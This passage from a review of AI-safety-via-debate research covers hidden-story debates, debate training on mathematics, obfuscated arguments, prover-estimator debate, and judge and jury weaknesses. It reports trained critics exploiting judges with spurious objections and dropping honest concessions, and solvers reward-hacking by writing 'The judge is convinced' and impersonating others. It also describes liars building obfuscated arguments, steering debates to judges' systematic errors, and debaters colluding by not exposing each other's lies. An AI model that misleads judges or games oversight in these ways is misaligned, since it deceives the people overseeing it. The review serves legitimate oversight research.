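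Khan and colleagues had likewise found that extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate. An opponent may still be useful in training, even if its replies add little to the finished transcript. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that unsupported claims look weaker beside a case backed by evidence, so debaters, unlike consultants, have a reason to present evidence.

The result bears on debate's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the judge reaches the same verdicts without any refutations, high accuracy gives little reason to believe that claim. It shows that the honest side usually had better evidence to quote.

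### Training on mathematics with nothing hidden

Two 2026 studies, both cited by Carro and colleagues, trained debaters on mathematics problems that the judge could see, without assigning sides. One copy of a model wrote a solution and another copy criticized it. A weaker model then decided whether to accept the solution, and both copies learned from the verdict. Because the solver chose its own answer, these studies could measure whether training produced more correct answers, which the hidden-text studies could not.

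In the first, by Wells and colleagues, the share of correct solutions rose during training. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable.

The two findings are compatible because the solver can learn from the judge's verdicts as long as correct solutions earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 90% of the solutions are correct, the judge is right 27.5% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip. Yet a correct solution is four times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward. Judge accuracy, the main measure in the hidden-text experiments, can therefore be a poor guide to what the solver learns. The judge's errors still matter because the same model plays both solver and critic, and training rewards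 the critic for misleading the judge.

The model that Wells and colleagues trained in the first study could already solve most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues, who ran the second study at Google DeepMind, think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model artificially by limiting the length of its reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model adapting to a tight limit.

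Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the solver and the critic, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two thirds of the problems itself. The judge saw everything except the private reasoning that the solver and critic wrote before their answers. It voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

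The baseline was ordinary training on AI feedback, in which the judge rates the solution without hearing from a critic. The solver trained this way became steadily better at winning the judge's approval while its solutions got worse, a failure known as *reward hacking*. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the reference answers for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

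The solver's peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate (74.7%) than without a critic (72.6%). It reached 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak was really higher at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

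The benefit depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words on each critique. In early trials without one, the critic's objections grew much longer, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Khan and colleagues had also needed word limits, but their debaters had not trained against the judge, so the same bias had less chance to grow.

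### What training did to honesty

Training also removed the concessions that had complicated earlier experiments. Kenton and colleagues instructed their critic to put the truth before winning and to confirm any correct solution. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. A critic with more adversarial instructions behaved the same way by the end. The willingness to concede, which Khan and colleagues saw in prompted models, may therefore disappear when models are trained to win.

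The solver moved in the opposite direction when, in a separate test, Kenton and colleagues told it to give wrong answers. At first it followed the instruction, sometimes even mentioning it in the solution. As training continued, it stopped following the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. Correct solutions were apparently easier to defend than wrong ones. However, the same thing happened without a critic, so debate was not the cause. Kenton and colleagues call an instruction to misbehave a relatively mild test. A model that had acquired a deceptive aim through training might be harder to correct.

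They also found that rebuttal helped a weakened judge. With its step-by-step reasoning turned off and its reply limited to fewer than 50 words, the judge could no longer solve most problems by itself. It was then more reliable with a critic than without one, and more reliable still when the solver could reply to the critic. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the ordinary judge, the solver's reply made no difference. This fits the idea that a judge needs the exchange more when it is less able to check the answer alone. GPT-4-Turbo may seldom have needed the exchange when judging an 8B model's debates about quotes.

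In a final experiment, where no text was hidden from the judge, the critic could identify wrong solutions but struggled to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong well when rewarded for doing so, but it learned only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade. The task was also demanding because the judge had to rule on the final answer, which could be right even if the reasoning was flawed, so the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. In the hidden-text debates, by contrast, the honest side usually lost because it had not shown the judge the right passage.

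## Objections to debate that a hidden text leaves untested

An honest debater in a story debate can lose by overlooking the right passage, but a more careful reader would find it. The main objections to debate concern harder cases, such as a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find, or a judge who sees the decisive evidence and is not persuaded by it.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

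In the prime-counting example, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted, because the theory gives him unlimited computing power. Real debaters may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running experiments in which people debated physics questions. The judges were online workers who had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easier physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters could often build an obfuscated argument, which is long and has so few false steps that neither side could find them.

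Suppose two engineers, Alice and Bob, know from a reliable simulation that a bridge design is unsafe. Alice, who has to defend the design, claims first that the northern pier stands on solid rock, and second that if it does, the bridge is safe. If the pier stands on rock, the second claim is false, because the bridge is unsafe. If it doesn't, the first claim is false, while the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition fails. Exactly one claim is therefore false, but Bob cannot say which because neither engineer has seen the ground survey.

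Alice then defends each claim the same way, with two smaller claims built around another fact that neither of them knows. One of these four claims is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. A sound argument with 1,024 true steps would look almost the same to this judge. Bob can only say that any given step might be wrong, and a dishonest Bob would say the same about the sound argument.

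Barnes and Christiano give this construction in formal logic, along with a looser recipe for ordinary language. The liar picks a supporting claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The claim would probably be true if the false answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. After repeating this step many times, the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied.

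They had found remedies for other dishonest tactics, but not for obfuscated arguments. For example, to stop a debater from later changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement, they let the opponent question a saved copy of that debater that did not know how the debate had continued. In debates between people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part stood in for the copy.

Bob can sometimes succeed by arguing that Alice's whole approach is suspect. For example, fast tests can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. If Alice claims that such a number has no factor in any of a long list of ranges, Bob can explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test, so his failure to find one is little evidence for her claim. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. In debates about physics, however, the honest arguments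 were also long and fragile. One had around 30 steps and another had more than 20 with much still to unpack, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a final step to side with the honest debater.

A liar would find this tactic hard to use in a debate about a short story. Both debaters have read the story, so Bob can reread it to find the false claim, but he can't work out the contents of a ground survey he hasn't seen, however careful he is. Khan and colleagues also set word limits that leave little room for a long argument.

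A proper test for obfuscated arguments would use questions that debaters can answer without being able to show the judge how they reached the answer, and it would reward the dishonest side for building long arguments. Elasky and colleagues' programming problems had some of the features such a test needs. But the faults in the programs were the proposer's own mistakes, and the critic could often name an input that exposed them. Irving considers later oversight experiments too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and hopes to build datasets that probe for them.

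### Prover-estimator debate

The doubly efficient protocols of 2023 prevent obfuscation by making Alice write out every step in a form that a person could check. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short when written for another AI system to check may be infeasibly long when written for a person.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the arguments short and change who has to find the flaw. Alice is the *prover*, and Bob is an *estimator* who only assigns probabilities:

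1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how likely he thinks "yes" is. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw using Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These probabilities imply a new figure for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If she named the wrong direction, she loses and Bob gains.
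5. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4. At the last level, a person's judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

The stakes rise with each round, so that a debater who catches an error late can make up for earlier losses.

In the bridge example, Bob puts the chance that the bridge is safe at 0%. He gives Alice's two claims 50% each and adds that exactly one is false, which fits his earlier 0%, so Alice gains nothing. She then splits the claim about the pier. If the pier stands on rock, both smaller claims are true; otherwise one is false, so Bob gives each of them 75%. At the next level he says 87.5%, and after ten splits, 1,023 in 1,024. A person then checks one small claim. It is almost certainly true, in which case Bob was off by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the rare case that it is false, Alice loses heavily if she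 called Bob's figure too low. To gain on average, she would need to know where the flaw is.

In ordinary debate, Alice wins if nobody can find the flaw in her argument. Here she has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, so Bob wins if neither of them can find a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with somewhat more computation than Alice, can always find probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. In their general method, the computation required includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the splits have to be small.

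The protocol has a weakness when Alice is honest and Bob is not. Suppose her argument depends on every one of 1,000 subclaims, all of which are true. Bob can give each a 99.9% chance of being true and still maintain that one of them is false. Because each estimate is nearly right, Alice has little to object to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*, which means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a small number. Alice's argument has a ρ of 1,000, whereas the claim that most studies support a drug has a ρ of 4 if two thirds of them do.

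A programmer can often provide this stability by running enough tests that the program probably works even if Bob doubts any one of them. But some correct arguments have no stable version, and the protocol rejects them. This makes the method less useful, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept it because an honest Bob can still defeat a false argument, whether or not it is stable.

The theorem also requires an honest Alice to be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument, and it assumes the person's final judgement is correct. The deeper the debate, the less often these conditions may fail. With ρ at 4 and ten levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if stability fails on at most about one question in 420 million. The same limit applies to how often she cannot answer the subclaims. With three levels, the limit is one in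 25,600. The reward for a correct opening answer shrinks at the same rate, so in a deep debate it may be too small for a model to learn from. These are worst-case guarantees, and training may work under looser conditions.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability. Three researchers who joined as co-authors found and corrected it. Experimenters can use Alice's average reward to judge whether training has succeeded, because it falls below a known level if her arguments are unstable or she cannot answer her own subclaims.

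### Judges who cannot follow the argument

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell called for social scientists to help run experiments on human judges, because most AI safety researchers lack the training to design them. Such experiments could test, among other things, their suspicion that debate does harm when the judge's ability is below some threshold.

To find a threshold, experimenters would need judges of different abilities who all see the same task and can sometimes answer correctly alone. Hidden-story tasks are poorly suited to this because the passages are in ordinary English and a judge without the story starts near 50% accuracy. A confusing debate usually leaves that accuracy unchanged, and debate would visibly lower it only if the liar won most of the time. Harm is easier to see on tasks where nothing is hidden, as it was with Gemma 3 4B in Carro and colleagues'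 experiment.

Carro and colleagues also tested two other small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and debate improved neither. They suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. But their human judges did benefit from debate, even though they probably knew less about the topics than any of the models. A single scale of ability does not explain this well, since people may know little about a subject and still be good at comparing arguments.

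The threshold may also depend on the procedure. In the mathematics training by Kenton and colleagues, letting the solver reply to the critic made up for part of a weakened judge's disadvantage, bringing the solver's accuracy close to what it had reached with the ordinary judge and a critic but no reply. With no critic, the solver learned to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced" and to impersonate others. Kenton and colleagues think the speed at which a judge's reliability declines during training may matter more than its overall reliability.

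### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges are unlikely to have an opinion about a science-fiction story they have never heard of, so the effect of a debate is easy to measure. Recchia and colleagues point out that a judge ideally has no prior view and does not know which answer the model favours. But many real judges would start with a belief about the subject or about the AI system. For example, a person checking whether a system is safe might assume that it is because it is generally competent.

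In the main experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They gave a first opinion and then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right. Half of them also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. After about 20 minutes of research online, they all gave a final opinion.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Participants tended to count a failure to find contradicting information as support, and one wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The two groups answered 73% and 74% of questions correctly, about the same as the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with GPT-4. Legal, medical and language experts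 expected only 39% of the guiding questions written for GPT-4's wrong answers to help a non-expert find the truth.

Recchia and colleagues did not test a debate, in which an opponent would supply the contradicting information, but an opponent faces a harder task with these judges than with people who have no reason to trust either side. Deference may also have affected Bowman and colleagues' earlier trial with an unreliable chatbot. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that trial and found that participants got more MMLU questions right when they exchanged fewer messages with the model. This would make sense if people answered what they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. They did not find this pattern for the questions about stories.

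To test whether debate can overcome prior beliefs, experimenters need to record what judges believe beforehand, and a fair number of those beliefs must be wrong. Rahman and colleagues (2025), whose design influenced Carro and colleagues' study, had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge disputed factual claims. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among those with mainstream views, but by only 4.7% among the sceptics, who more often started out wrong.

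Carro and colleagues sorted participants by whether they held a true or false general belief about a topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft had ever existed. Debate corrected far more wrong answers than it introduced. To check whether people had changed their minds about the topic as a whole, the researchers had a separate group read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about another, for example an accident in 2000 after a debate about aviation policy in the 1970s. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but this was not clearly better than chance. Since most people knew little about these topics, the study is better evidence about weak beliefs than about firm political or moral convictions.

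The results were less encouraging for language models whose beliefs came from the researchers' instructions. The table shows how often these models chose the right statement.

| Judge | True belief, before → after debate | False belief, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Improved | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Improved | 3.5% → 20.2% |

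Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards whatever belief they started with. When Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a false belief, it improved a good deal but was still wrong four times out of five. The models had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if they read strong enough reasons. The results may therefore partly reflect how each model balanced conflicting instructions, which differs from a person giving up a belief.

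### Rhetoric about a story the judge has not read

A hidden story rules out beliefs about the subject, but not every bias. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used four detective stories with known culprits. One language model accused the culprit, and another accused an innocent suspect whom many earlier readers had thought guilty. Each of 369 people read one debate but not the story.

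Each side described the case, made its accusation and then replied to the other. In most debates, one side also used a rhetorical technique in its last two speeches. It used information introduced early to anchor the judge's view, wrote more, relied on logical fallacies or used professional-sounding jargon. The researchers applied each technique sometimes to the true case and sometimes to the false one, and left the opponent's speeches unchanged.

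On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually significant. The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary use, because the researchers kept only debates in which the technique changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and moved none the other way. This filter is less artificial than it looks, because a model trained to win would also select for persuasive techniques.

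Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a technique. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed order, with the honest side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference that Liu and colleagues attribute to speaking order may come from the stories themselves. The average is about 52%, far below the 88% that people reached in Khan and colleagues' debates. A detective story usually requires the reader to infer the answer from clues rather than find it in a single sentence. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others. Hiding a text can therefore make judging difficult if the story itself is a puzzle.

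### Errors that a debater can aim for

A judge's random mistakes partly cancel out over many debates, but a debater can learn to steer towards predictable ones. The UK AI Security Institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that both the institute's own debate safety case and Anthropic's research agenda identify such predictable errors as a weak point.

Suppose a debate could end on any one of 1,000 small claims, and the judge decides 99% of them correctly. If the claim were picked at random, the judge would be wrong in 1% of debates. But the judge gets ten of the claims wrong, and a dishonest debater who can steer the debate to one of those ten wins every time.

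According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that what matters is how the judge performs on the worst claims a debater can reach. As a partial remedy, they propose juries whose members differ enough to make different mistakes.

To test the objection, researchers would have to train debaters hard against a judge and then look for claims on which the judge reliably fails, which they could do with a hidden text. The skills that Arnesen and colleagues' debaters learned on hidden stories carried over to a second judge, but both judges were versions of GPT-4 and may have shared weaknesses. Checking quotes also rules out invented evidence, one of the easiest ways to mislead a judge. Critics trained on mathematics with nothing hidden did learn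 to exploit the judge.

The case for juries depends on judges making independent mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 94% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same ones. A debater who finds a shared weakness also defeats all five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures this problem in panels of language models that evaluate text. Nine judges provided only about as much independent information as two, and the best single judge did better than the whole panel.

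Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury. With human judges, votes weighted by confidence were right 45.8% of the time before a debate and 65.3% after it, while ordinary majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before and 62.5% after. Most of this improvement came from the debate itself. Individual voters were right 61.3% of the time, so voting added at most about four points. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

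Expanding juries of language models from three members to seven did not reliably make them more accurate. Discussion also made judges conform. In three-member juries of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the jury had to agree, the minority changed in 53.8% of cases and the majority in 5.1%. Some judges were the only one on their jury given the true belief, and others were the only one given the false belief. The first group gave up correct answers more often than the second group adopted them, even though the first group was more confident.

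Juries made up of different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed juries from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of juries with seven copies of one model. Members of the mixed juries were also assigned different personalities and backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the mixture of models caused the improvement. In all these debates, the researchers assigned the statements in advance, so no debater could search for claims that a particular jury would misjudge. The experiments therefore show how juries handle ordinary arguments, but not whether they would stop a debater who was looking for their weaknesses.

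### Knowledge without a passage to quote

Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which debate is designed for, from knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in data. An experienced physicist may sense that one of two approaches to a problem will become messy, without being able to explain why to someone who has not solved hundreds of similar problems. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably 90% confident of an answer much more often than they can, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check.

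This difficulty makes obfuscated arguments harder to answer. The physicist may sense that the liar's argument is flawed but be unable to tell the judge which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore considered ways for people to trust what a model has learned from data without making it defend each conclusion in a debate.

Debates over a hidden story don't test knowledge that is hard to put into words, because the answer rests on a text the debaters can quote. Debates about little-known science come somewhat closer, because the models argue from what they learned in training, but facts such as when an aircraft flew are still easy to state in a sentence. A better experiment would use a model that has learned from many examples to predict something a laboratory can check, such as how a protein folds. Two copies of the model would argue before a judge who has neither the laboratory result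 nor the model's training.

The honest copy could still cite its track record. If its intuition has been right in 95 of the last 100 similar cases, a judge can understand that without sharing the intuition. But the dishonest copy is the same model and has the same record, so the judge needs to find out which copy is reporting its intuition truthfully.

### What a safety case would need

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues use four main claims to argue that a system is honest enough to deploy: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest while in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

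The claim that the system is good at debate requires evidence, beyond a high win rate, that training explored enough strategies to rule out the two copies holding back, for instance by not exposing each other's lies. Buhl and colleagues suggest ways to establish this but do not know whether any will work. Training experiments on hidden stories show that models can improve at debate, but not that they have found the best strategies.

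Most of the objections above bear on whether debating well is linked to being honest. That link requires that the honest side can find flaws and that human judgements contain no errors a debater can exploit. Elasky and colleagues say they test only a narrower prerequisite, whether debate gives a weaker judge more accurate labels on problems where software can check the answer. Hidden-text experiments test a similar prerequisite for judges who lack a document. Neither kind of experiment tests the claims about honesty during use and tolerance of errors, because these depend on how a particular system behaves after deployment.

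| Objection | What a test needs | Does a hidden story supply it? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments | Long arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate | No, because both debaters can search the whole story | People built such arguments about physics; prover-estimator debate offers a theoretical answer under strict conditions |
| Judges who cannot follow | Judges of different abilities who see the whole task | No, because the passages are easy to read | Some small models became less accurate; a reply from the solver helped a weakened judge |
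| Prior beliefs | Judges with recorded beliefs, many of them wrong | No, because judges do not know the story | Debate corrected people with weak beliefs; results for models were mixed |
| Rhetorical bias | The same case with and without a persuasive technique | Yes | Techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 points in debates chosen for their effect on models |
| Systematic judge errors | Debaters trained to find a judge's weaknesses | Partly, though checked quotes rule out some tactics | Critics exploited judges in mathematics training; diverse juries showed some promise against ordinary arguments |
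| Knowledge without quotable evidence | Debaters who are right because of experience they cannot put into words | No, because the answer rests on the text | Physics experts had trouble justifying their intuitions to laypeople |
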